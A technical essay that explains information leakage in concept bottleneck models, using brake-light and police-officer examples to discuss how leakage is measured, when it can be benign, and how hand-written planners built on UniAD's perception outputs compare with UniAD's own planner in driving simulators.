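The car brakes in a quarter of scenes, so the entropy of braking is −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.811 bits. It never brakes when there is no vehicle, which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, and brakes half the time when there is one, which leaves 1 bit. Each case makes up half of the scenes, so the average remaining uncertainty is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits. The true concept, whether there is a vehicle, therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about braking.

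The score carries all 0.811 bits because it is 0.95 exactly when the car brakes. The leakage is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. Yet rounding the score at 0.5 gives the right answer about the vehicle in every scene, so the network's measured concept accuracy would be 100%.

A planner could drive perfectly here by braking whenever the score exceeds 0.9. Suppose an engineer confirms each detected vehicle by setting its score to 1. The confirmation is correct and changes no answer on the screen, but the car now also brakes for vehicles whose brake lights are off, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Deleting the vehicle would stop the car from braking, as the engineer would expect if the planner used the concept properly, so this test would not reveal that the planner was reading the brake lights from the vehicle score.

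### Measuring leakage

Correlation can miss this kind of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that makes the parts of a network's internal representation uncorrelated, and could still predict each concept from parts that were supposed to represent others. Later measures use mutual information, which also detects relationships that correlation misses.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, applied two published measures. Both subtract the information in the true concepts from the information in the predicted ones. Concepts-task leakage does this for what each concept reveals about the final label and takes the average over all concepts. Interconcept leakage does it for what one concept reveals about another and takes the average over all pairs. Without any rescaling, and with k concepts, the definitions are

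Concepts-task leakage = (1/k) · Σ_j [ I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y) ]

Interconcept leakage = average over pairs i ≠ j of [ I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j) ]

In the brake-light example, suppose the network also has a perfectly accurate yes-or-no output for "brake lights lit". The vehicle score leaks 0.5 bits about braking and the brake-light output leaks nothing, so concepts-task leakage is 0.25 bits. The two true concepts are independent, but the vehicle score reveals the state of the lights whenever there is a vehicle, which is half the time, so interconcept leakage is 0.5 bits.

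Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity, the information that the predicted concepts add about the label for someone who already knows all the true ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

If "vehicle ahead" is the only labelled concept, this measure also gives 0.5 bits. If "brake lights lit" is labelled too, it gives zero, because the true values of the two concepts determine whether the car brakes and the scores add no further information. Zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the model uses anything outside the list of concepts. The other two measures are more useful to a passenger who wants to know what the word "vehicle" on the screen stands for, because they still detect that the vehicle score carries information about the brake lights.

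These entropies are unknown for real data, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from both the true and predicted concepts. For each classifier, they compute the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. The estimated leakage is the first average minus the second.

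They tested the method on artificial data with up to 200 concepts and 10,000 examples, where they could set the amount of leakage. The estimates mostly fell when the real leakage did, but how well they followed it depended heavily on the type of classifier. Boosted decision trees followed it best. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although a true amount of information cannot be negative. Negative estimates can arise because the method subtracts one imperfect number from another, and a classifier with more inputs sometimes predicts worse when it has little training data. The researchers had not yet tried the measure on real data.

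### What the scores reveal about a model

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of cartoon robot pictures, which a model must sort into two fictional types. The concepts describe body parts, such as the shape of the head. In one version, the concept list names only the six foot shapes that appear in the training images, while the test images have ten. So no concept describes the feet of 40% of the test robots, although foot shape matters for the type.

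The researchers compared a standard concept bottleneck model with three variants. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector, a probabilistic model represents it as a random variable, and an energy-based model learns to detect concepts and predict the label together. The table gives each model's two leakage scores, and its accuracy before and after the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with their true values for every robot selected for correction.

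| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

The models with more leakage gained less from correction, as one would expect if a correction erases extra information that the label predictor had been using. The evidence is weak because there are only four models and the leakage scores come from a single training run. The pattern also changes when only one or three concepts per robot are corrected, which slightly lowers or barely changes the energy-based model's accuracy.

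The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the label directly from the image until somebody corrects a concept. Its concepts are a side output, like the boxes in PARA-Drive. The label does not depend on them, so encoding extra information in them would not improve the prediction. A leakage score near zero is therefore reassuring only if the model cannot bypass its concepts when it predicts the label.

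Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether leaked information affected the predictions by intervening with each model's own answers. They rounded the model's probability for a concept to yes or no and put the result back as if a person had supplied it. This changes no answers, so a model that used only the answers should predict the same label as before.

In a bottleneck model with concepts written by a language model, this lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 7.8 percentage points, and supplying the true answers lowered it by the same amount. The label predictor evidently used the fine detail of the scores, which any correction destroys, whether or not the new answer is right. On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept in a model of this type reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, although the researchers trained that model only once.

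Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. If a network is 55% sure that a robot has knees, a good label predictor should rely on that answer less than on one given with 99% confidence, but rounding turns both into "yes". Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show that this can matter. A model reached 52% accuracy with rounded concepts and 95% when it could also use its uncertainty. The own-answers test cannot distinguish the loss of this uncertainty from the loss of information about something like the brake lights.

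By contrast, the standard model in the table had some leakage in its scores, but rounding them to yes or no did not change its accuracy. Its label predictor had learned from true yes-or-no values and apparently made no use of the extra detail in the scores.

### Causes of leakage

Joint training leaks more when the concept loss has a low weight λ, because the encoder can then shape the scores to suit the final label with little penalty. Makonnen and colleagues trained joint models on artificial data and found that estimated leakage fell steadily as λ rose. In the three-number experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a high λ restrained the model, which then predicted the label much less accurately than an ordinary network.

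That drop in accuracy points to another cause of leakage, a concept list that omits something the label depends on. Training on the final loss then pushes the encoder to put the missing information into the scores of the listed concepts. Even a complete list does not entirely prevent leakage. When the model in the three-number experiment had labels for all three signs, the score for each sign still predicted the other two about 65% of the time, although the signs were independent.

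Leakage is easier when a representation can hold more information than its concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a decimal number can hold many more. The amount of leakage depends on design details unrelated to the concepts' meaning. In an artificial dataset from Mahinpei and colleagues, the final label could be predicted with 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts and 95.9% from the predicted concept scores. Squeezing those scores into the range from 0 to 1 reduced the second figure to 89.5%.

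A label predictor that is too simple for its task can also cause leakage. Suppose a label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true, and the label predictor can only add the two concept scores and compare the total with a threshold. If the scores are the true values, 0 or 1, the predictor must fail, because no single threshold can accept a total of 1 while rejecting both 0 and 2. Joint training can avoid this failure by adjusting the scores.

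| True concepts | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

A threshold of 1.25 now gives the right label every time. Both scores are still correct when rounded at 0.5, but each also depends on the other concept. The list of concepts was complete, and the encoder distorted the scores only to perform a computation that the label predictor could not.

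### Leakage in a latent query

Most of these causes are present in a driving network. Suppose a latent query has 256 numbers and its decoder head outputs a box described by ten: three for position, three for size, two for heading and two for velocity. If the head were linear, the query could change in at least 246 independent directions without changing the box. The query might well use these directions to store the state of the lights on the vehicle ahead, since the box doesn't encode them and they help predict how a human driver will brake.

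The experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that the query stores useful information in its spare room, which the existence of that room does not prove by itself. Their planner had far fewer collisions when it was given the forecasting module's queries than when it was given the module's boxes. Makonnen and colleagues make a similar comparison between two classifiers, but they measure the difference in bits instead of collisions. The difference in collisions is not quite a measurement of leakage, because the boxes were predicted, so some of it may come from decoding errors.

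A proper measurement in bits would be much harder. The published measures suit concepts with a few possible values and a label with a few classes, whereas a box and a planned path consist of continuous numbers. Sorting each of a box's ten numbers into ten bins would give ten billion possible boxes, and nuScenes has only 1,000 scenes. Makonnen and colleagues used classifiers that chose among five labels, so measuring leakage into a planned path would also require models that give probabilities for whole paths.

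Long vectors pose a deeper problem because two different scenes will almost never produce exactly the same 256 numbers. In principle, the query therefore identifies the scene and everything the images could reveal about the plan, so its theoretical leakage would be close to the maximum for nearly every network, good or bad. A classifier trained on limited data would recover only part of this information, and its estimate would depend as much on how good the classifier is as on the query. A single score with enough decimal places could also identify the scene in principle, but it gives a classifier far less usable information.

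Interconcept leakage is hard to measure in driving because road users are not independent. Vehicles in a queue slow down together, so their true boxes already carry information about one another, and one would have to estimate how much before calling the rest leakage. The number of road users also changes from scene to scene, so there is no fixed list of pairs to average over. Finally, the annotated boxes are not exact. If an annotation is 20 centimetres off and the query holds the correct position, the correction would count as leakage.

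Even a perfect measurement of leakage would not show what the planner does with the extra information. Skirzyński and colleagues studied a concept embedding model that gives each concept a vector of 16 numbers. For robots with foot shapes that no concept described, they found that a small classifier could tell from these vectors whether the feet were pointed or flat, with at least 99% accuracy. The model's label predictor made little use of this difference, because the vectors encoded it in a form that the predictor had not learned to use from the robots in the training images.

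### Concept errors, locality and reasoning shortcuts

Concept errors usually remove information. If a detector misses one vehicle in ten at random, its output contains less information about braking than the true concept does, and concepts-task leakage is negative. But errors that follow a pattern can leak. Suppose the network in the brake-light example can output only yes or no, and outputs "no vehicle" whenever the lights are off. It is wrong about the vehicle in a quarter of scenes, and its output contains all 0.811 bits of information about braking. A yes-or-no output can leak only if it is sometimes wrong, because an output that always equals the true value contains no other information. Checking concept accuracy can therefore rule out leakage in rounded concepts, but not in soft ones.

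Locality, which is separate from leakage, means that the network predicts a concept from the part of the image where the concept is, so that it predicts the colour of a bird's leg from the leg. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* (2025) studies locality and describes leakage as a different problem, in which concept predictions encode information specific to the label. Margeloiu and colleagues examined locality with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. In both the independently and jointly trained models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. The researchers caution that the mapping methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks.

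Either problem can occur without the other. A driving network might detect pedestrians partly from the stripes of a crossing. Its yes-or-no answer could be right in every recorded scene, and so contain no leakage, but might fail when somebody steps into the road away from a crossing. In the brake-light example, by contrast, the leaked information comes from the vehicle itself, so a saliency map for "vehicle ahead" would mark the vehicle and would not reveal the leak.

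In a reasoning shortcut, a network reaches the right action from the wrong concepts. Suppose a fixed rule stops a car for a pedestrian or a red light, and engineers train the concept encoder mainly on whether the car should stop. An encoder that outputs "pedestrian" for every red light and "red light" for every pedestrian would make no mistakes about stopping, so the action loss would not correct it. The error would become dangerous if someone later changed the rule, for instance to allow a right turn on red when no pedestrian is crossing, because the car would then wait at empty crossings and turn when people were on them.

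None of the leakage measures would detect this swap. The two outputs together contain the same information as the two true concepts, so the measure from Makonnen and colleagues and interconcept leakage are both zero. In concepts-task leakage, one output gains what the other loses, so the average is also zero. To find the swap, an engineer would have to compare the outputs with labels for pedestrians and red lights, in scenes where only one of the two is present.

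## Incomplete labels and the case for some leakage

In experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model with labels for only two of three relevant concepts encoded information about the third in its scores. Driving networks also have incomplete labels, because no public dataset labels everything a driver responds to. A planner that used only the labelled concepts would drive worse than one that also used unlabelled information, so it is not obvious that engineers should eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that they should control it instead.

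### Completeness

A set of concepts is complete if, once their values are known, the input adds nothing useful for predicting the final output. With X for the input, C for the true concepts and Y for the final output, the condition is

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C) ≈ 0

In the brake-light example, knowing whether there is a vehicle ahead leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about braking. The camera image shows the brake lights and removes that uncertainty, so I(Y; X | C) is 0.5 bits and the single concept is incomplete. Adding the concept "brake lights lit" reduces I(Y; X | C) to zero. I(Y; X | C) is also an upper bound on the leakage that Makonnen and colleagues measure, because a network computes its concept scores from the image, and the scores can't contain more information about braking than the image does.

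Completeness depends on the output, so a list of labels that is complete for following a car may be incomplete for overtaking one. A complete list doesn't have to make the output predictable. If a driver turns off to run an errand, the image contains no sign of the errand, so leaving it out doesn't make the labels less complete.

### What driving labels leave out

Caesar and colleagues gave each nuScenes box a class, a position, a size, a heading and attributes for visibility, activity and pose. For the detection task, they merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, reducing the 23 classes to ten.

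| What a driver responds to | What the nuScenes labels record |
|---|---|
| A police officer's hand signal | A box and a pose, with the class "pedestrian" in the detection task |
| Brake lights on the vehicle ahead | The vehicle's box, activity and velocity, but not its lights |
| Debris on the road | A box in the full annotations, but no class in the detection task |
| A wet road | A note that the scene is rainy, if there are raindrops on the windscreen |

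Other labels partly fill some of these gaps. A vehicle's velocity shows that it is braking, only slightly later than its brake lights do. Omitting the officer's signal is more serious, because an officer can overrule a traffic light and no other label shows what the officer wants.

Researchers have begun to label some of the missing quantities separately. *TLD* (2024) added brake-light and turn-signal labels by hand to YouTube videos and to part of an existing dataset. Datasets of hand signals are harder to find. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists one public dataset of police gestures, with 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese signals. *Gesture Matters* (2026) mentions a second, which records body poses, but still describes pedestrian gesture datasets as scarce.

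Rare objects are a problem for any fixed list. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the driving logs of Waymo, a robotaxi company, for unusual situations. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, an automated search picked out 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. Scenes with debris, animals or furniture on the road form one of the three largest groups in the resulting dataset. Xu and colleagues note that scores based on collisions with annotated objects become impractical when the obstacle is something like a flock of birds.

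Adding missing labels can show whether they matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found traffic lights or signs in 59% of the nuScenes training samples, although few driving datasets label them in a structured way. When they trained VAD to detect these as an extra task, its average distance from the human path fell from 0.72 to 0.63 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.17%. VAD's internal vectors could have held the state of the lights without this extra task, but the network evidently did not learn it well enough from boxes, maps and human paths.

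*RedLight-VLA* (2026) reports mixed results. Its driving network learned to predict the traffic light and stop line that apply to the car, and its training also gave more weight to braking and moving off. The network overran the line at red lights slightly less often (6.8% instead of 7.3%), but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

### The argument for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's first premise is that concept labels are usually incomplete. Labelling is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. Other researchers have used large pretrained models to generate concepts automatically, but the resulting bottleneck models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the generated concepts are incomplete too. The driving labels are a good example of incomplete labels.

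The second premise is that when the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model needs information from outside the list. This follows from the definition, because a model that receives only the true concepts can't reduce its uncertainty about the output below H(Y | C), however well engineers train it. In the brake-light example, a planner that knows only whether there is a vehicle ahead can be right in at most 75% of scenes. To do better, it also needs the state of the lights. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a value judgement, supported by user studies, that people will rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for a more interpretable model. In driving, a loss of accuracy could cause collisions.

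The third premise, which draws most of the disagreement, is that unlabelled information need not interfere with interventions. In the brake-light example, confirming a vehicle erased the information about its lights only because a single number held both. If the network stored the information about the lights in a second number, an engineer could confirm the vehicle without changing that number, and the car would still brake correctly.

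### Sufficiency and localization

Espinosa Zarlenga turns this separation into a definition of benign leakage. The representation of concept i, written Ĉ_i, has two parts. The concept-aligned part C̄_i is what an intervention changes, and the residual R_i is everything else. R stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means "every concept except i". Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

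Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the useful information in the input that the concepts leave out. Localization means that the information about a concept is in the part of the representation that an intervention changes, so the label predictor must get it from there.

Suppose "vehicle ahead" is the only concept and the residual holds only the state of the brake lights. If we already know whether there is a vehicle, the residual adds 0.5 bits about braking. The image could add no more than that, so sufficiency holds. The left side of the localization condition is also 0.5 bits. Now suppose the residual also holds a copy of the vehicle prediction. Sufficiency still holds, but the left side of the localization condition drops to zero because the concept-aligned part no longer adds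 anything. A planner could use the copy instead of that part, and then correcting the concept would not change the planner's output.

The right side of the localization condition is 0.311 bits in both cases, so even the clean arrangement does not satisfy the equality. This is because the vehicle gives more information about braking when the lights are already known to be on. The condition is therefore more useful as a warning against values near zero than as an exact target.

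### The full-intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training example, a program runs the concept encoder, sets every concept to its true value, leaves the residuals alone and runs the label predictor on the result. The term is the usual penalty for a wrong final label:

L_int = average of −log P_f(y | g(x | C := c))

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after the replacement, and P_f is the probability that the label predictor assigns to the correct label. A weight λ_int sets how much the term counts relative to the ordinary losses on concepts and final labels. If λ_int is very large, the label predictor in effect trains only on true concepts, as in independent training, but it can still use the residuals.

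A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), whose upper limit is I(Y; X | C). The proof assumes that each intervention already replaces the concept cleanly, so it does not guarantee localization. To argue for localization, Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training favours simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

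One experiment supports the hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, chose 22 of its neurons and applied the full-intervention loss to them as if they were concepts. Correcting those neurons then improved the network's answers, and the neurons came to match the concepts fairly well. Given one bird with a concept and one without it, a neuron ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

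The loss only weakly discourages copies, though. When the encoder predicts a concept correctly, the copy matches the true value, so the label predictor does equally well with either. The true value is better only when the encoder is wrong, and a good perception network makes few mistakes on its own training scenes.

### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment uses Koh and colleagues' bird task, whose attributes fall into 28 groups. Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven randomly chosen groups, which contained 22 concepts, and compared two models. The non-leaky model was an independently trained bottleneck. The leaky model gave its label predictor the same 22 concept outputs plus 500 unlabelled numbers. Those extra numbers are a bypass, which Espinosa Zarlenga also counts as leakage.

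With the full-intervention loss, the leaky model classified the species of 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the non-leaky model. Their concept scores on the ranking measure just described were almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%. The leaky model also did better overall as the researcher corrected more concepts.

Both label predictors were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could directly compare the five inputs with the largest weights in each model for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of its top five with the non-leaky model, even though the leaky model had 522 inputs. Two non-leaky models from different training runs shared 4.45. A leaky model trained without the special loss shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model.

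The experiment shows that a model can use a large bypass and still respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern on four more image tasks, although on one of them, with about 20 images per class, the bypass needed heavy dropout to stop it memorising the training set. The weights are less convincing as evidence that the two models reason alike. Even when a model has five large weights, 500 small ones can have a large combined effect. They must have had one here, because the unlabelled numbers helped the leaky model get an extra quarter of the birds right.

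### What a person loses

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this dependence directly. They run a model twice, once normally and once with its side channel replaced by values that do not depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree. Models trained only for accuracy scored low even when they didn't need the side channel, as in a task where they added two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves. Debot and Marra also point out that a model can improve a great deal when someone corrects its concepts and still rely heavily on its side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga's main evidence, that a model responds well to interventions, therefore doesn't show how much of a decision the concepts explain.

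In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model learns to encode information about spread in its concept scores. A doctor who reads the scores can't follow the recommendation, because part of the reason for it is missing. Nor can the doctor safely correct the tumour grade, because the correction may also change the encoded information about spread.

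Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list limits every model, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is only half right, because a non-leaky model uses nothing except the displayed concepts. An incomplete list of concepts can't explain why the correct treatment is correct, but a person can still use it to fully reconstruct why the non-leaky model chose the treatment it did. The passenger in the braking car wants this kind of explanation, an account of why the car braked.

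Espinosa Zarlenga has a better answer on side effects, since the special loss made corrections work in models where they had previously failed. But the loss can't help if the correction itself erases the leaked information. In a test with nine of 85 animal concepts, bottleneck models trained with the loss and using a single score per concept were more accurate than the non-leaky model before any correction. Their accuracy then dropped with the first corrections.

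### Leakage poisoning

A model may respond well to corrections in familiar conditions and badly in unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They trained several kinds of concept model on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs with random black and white specks.

One of these was a concept embedding model, which computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the right vector, but the vector still comes from the image. If the image is unusual, both vectors may be unlike any the label predictor was trained on, and selecting the correct one does not fix that. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. An ordinary bottleneck model avoids it because a correction writes a fixed number, such as 1, into the bottleneck whatever the image looks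 like.

The results matched this account. After the researchers corrected every concept, the ordinary bottleneck model was equally accurate on clean and speckled photographs, but the embedding model was much less accurate on speckled ones. Even before corrections, specks covering 5% of the pixels reduced the embedding model's accuracy on the bird task with 22 concepts from 74.4% to 24.1%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person supplies some true concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal predictor that knows only those values. Leaked information should therefore never make a corrected model worse than it would be with no leaked information. Under this standard, a planner given the true positions of all road users should drive at least as well in strange weather as a good planner that has only those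 positions.

Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part, which is the same for all images, and a residual from the current image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂)) · residual

H(p̂) is the entropy of the concept prediction, between 0 and 1 bit. The residual has its full effect when the prediction is certain and no effect when it is completely uncertain. This helps with noisy images because they tend to make concept predictions uncertain. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard in the noise tests, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report gains of up to about 48% over the embedding model. MixCEM did not always recover its full accuracy when concepts were missing from the list, and it may fail when an image is so degraded that even a person can't tell the concept's true value.

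### Shortcuts and the safety case

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but not in general. The 2026 position paper accepts that shortcuts matter and that leakage may make them easier to learn, but sets them aside because they affect neural networks of every kind, not just concept models.

That is a fair way to limit the subject of a research paper on concept models. But a safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a car is safe enough for a particular use, has to cover the ways the car might fail, whether or not other networks fail in the same way. In the ego-status experiments on nuScenes, a network with no camera input matched planners that used six cameras, which shows how strong a shortcut can be in driving.

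The bottleneck's design also affects which shortcuts a model can use. In the leakage-poisoning study, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on birds whose backgrounds matched their species, then tested them on birds with mismatched backgrounds. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was over ten percentage points more accurate than another embedding model. The researchers think the fixed vectors helped by blocking information unrelated to the concepts. If so, shortcuts depend partly on leakage, and an engineer who allows leakage needs evidence about what information gets through.

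Closing every bypass would not remove shortcuts either. A network may detect pedestrians from the stripes of a crossing, and a planner that receives only its yes-or-no labels would inherit the error. But the engineer could list the labels and test each one, which is not possible with 500 unlabelled numbers.

### An officer at a green light

Suppose a car approaches a green light at a junction, where a police officer stands at the side of the lane with one palm raised. The human drivers in the training recordings stopped for such hand signals. The labels include the traffic light and a box for the officer, classed as "pedestrian", but not the hand signal.

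A planner that reads only these labels gets no information about the officer's palm. If it treats the officer like anyone else standing at the kerb, it drives through. This failure would be easy to explain from the display, but that wouldn't protect the officer. Engineers could make the planner stop for every person near the lane, but then it would also stop when the officer waved it on.

A planner that reads latent queries could do better, because the officer's query might contain the position of the arm. If the leakage is benign, the arm's position is in the residual and remains intact when an engineer corrects the officer's position by half a metre, so the car still stops. This is the strongest reason to accept Espinosa Zarlenga's view in driving, where the unlabelled information may prevent an injury.

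The query might not contain the arm signal, because training rewards the network for encoding it only in scenes where it changes the path, and such scenes are rare. Even models pretrained on a wide range of images have trouble with these signals. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) describes two small test sets, one with eight clips of an actor and the other with unlabelled footage of police directing cars around a bike race. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reports pilot evidence that models working from video alone don't yet interpret traffic gestures reliably enough for safety-critical decisions.

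The scene also shows how leakage poisoning could arise in a car. At night, the officer may wear a reflective coat and signal with a lit baton that never appeared in training. The network could detect a pedestrian with near certainty and still treat the baton as a signal to go. Correcting the officer's box wouldn't help, because the box would already be right. MixCEM's safeguard might not help either, since it weakens the residual only when the network's confidence in the concept, here the pedestrian, is low.

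Adding a label for hand signals would satisfy both sides in this scene, if there were enough examples to learn it from. But the list would still be incomplete, because the next unlabelled thing might be a mattress on the road or a patch of ice. Some leakage therefore looks better for driving than none, provided that engineers test it in unfamiliar conditions. However, leakage could still mislead the passenger, who sees a green light and a pedestrian at the kerb on the screen and would probably conclude that the car stopped because the pedestrian was too close.

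Debot and Marra's comparison suggests a way to warn the passenger. The car could compute a second plan with the residuals replaced by values that do not depend on the scene. If the normal plan was to stop and the second was to drive on, the display could show that something unlabelled had affected the decision. It could not show that the cause was a raised hand. The second plan would also be informative only if engineers had trained the planner to drive sensibly without its residuals.

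## Driving with nothing but the decoded outputs

A planner that receives only boxes, forecasts and road masks is easy to inspect but might drive badly. In open-loop tests by Weng and colleagues, a learned planner did much worse with a single decoded output than with the matching latent queries. Results were much more favorable to decoded outputs in later closed-loop experiments, where the planner received several of them together.

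### A braking rule from 2024

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built a simulator that renders camera images from 14 nuScenes recordings. They inserted a car that would cause a collision after about four seconds if the test car carried on as before. The inserted car stood in the lane, came head-on or crossed from the side. A run scored 5 if there was no collision and otherwise

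4 · max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r)

where v_i is the impact speed and v_r is the impact speed if the test car had done nothing.

To compare with UniAD and VAD, the researchers wrote a simple rule that uses only the detected objects and the car's own speed. The car brakes if the network detects an object less than two seconds ahead and within two metres to either side, and otherwise keeps its speed.

| Planner | Average score | Collisions, standing car | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, side |
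|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without its optimiser | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with its optimiser | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

UniAD's perception detected the stationary car at least 97% of the time at distances of 5 to 25 metres, but its learned planner usually drove into it without braking.

The average score overstates how well the rule avoided collisions. Across all scenarios it crashed about as often as UniAD with the optimiser (69.9% against 68.7%), but at lower speeds. Braking could not prevent the head-on collisions, which the researchers designed so that only steering would help. The rule also doesn't use forecasts, so it probably braked too late for crossing cars. With VAD's detections it scored 2.67, slightly less than VAD's own planner with a similar optimiser added (2.75). The detections were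 clearly good enough for stopping behind a stationary car, but nobody had yet connected a complete planner to them.

### Sixteen textbook planners

In November 2026, Look replaced only UniAD's planner, keeping its trained perception frozen. The hand-written replacements received the detected road users, their forecasts for the next six seconds, the predicted vehicle occupancy and a mask of the drivable area. They also received the car's speed, acceleration and yaw rate and a left, right or straight command. They had no detailed map and no access to UniAD's latent queries or BEV features.

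Each planner combines a path source, which determines where to drive, with a trajectory method, which sets how fast to drive and how far to deviate from the path. Look implemented four of each, which makes sixteen planners.

The simplest way to produce a path is to draw a reference line along the predicted road and ignore obstacles. A* searches a grid for the lowest-penalty route around stationary objects. Hybrid A* does the same but allows only curves that a car can follow, and RRT* builds a path from random samples.

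Among the trajectory methods, the lattice generates many candidate trajectories and takes the cheapest one without a collision. The s–t search keeps the path fixed and chooses only the speed along it. The dynamic window method picks a single arc from the speeds and turning rates that the car can reach in half a second. The optimisation method solves

minimise Σ_k J_k, subject to x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k)

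Here x_k is the car's state at step k, u_k is the steering and acceleration, f is a simple model of how a car moves, and J_k penalizes discomfort, wrong speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and leaving the road. The solver starts from several initial guesses and keeps the solution with the lowest total penalty among those with no forecast collisions.

Look tested the planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts cars into them. Its driving score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average score for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Look tuned the planners on nuScenes and used the same settings in HUGSIM. UniAD's own planner, with its optimiser on, scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios.

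| Path source | Lattice | Optimisation | s–t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's planner, six of them by more than two standard errors. The other seven scored lower, two of them by more than two standard errors. Picking the best of sixteen after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead a little, but that lead is 9.7 points, about seven times its standard error, and a second planner led by 9.0.

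All sixteen planners received the same kinds of output from the same network, but their scores differed by up to 15.6 points. Any one planner's score is therefore only a lower limit on how well a car could drive from those outputs. Even the planners that scored below UniAD collided less often per step than it did. They scored lower because they drove slowly and completed less of the route, which is little evidence of what was missing from the boxes.

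### Results by type of inserted car

| Inserted car | Gain (± one standard error) | Hybrid A* with optimisation | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the road | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Coming head-on | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing the road | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Driving the same way | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| More than one type | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
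| No inserted car | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering towards the test car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

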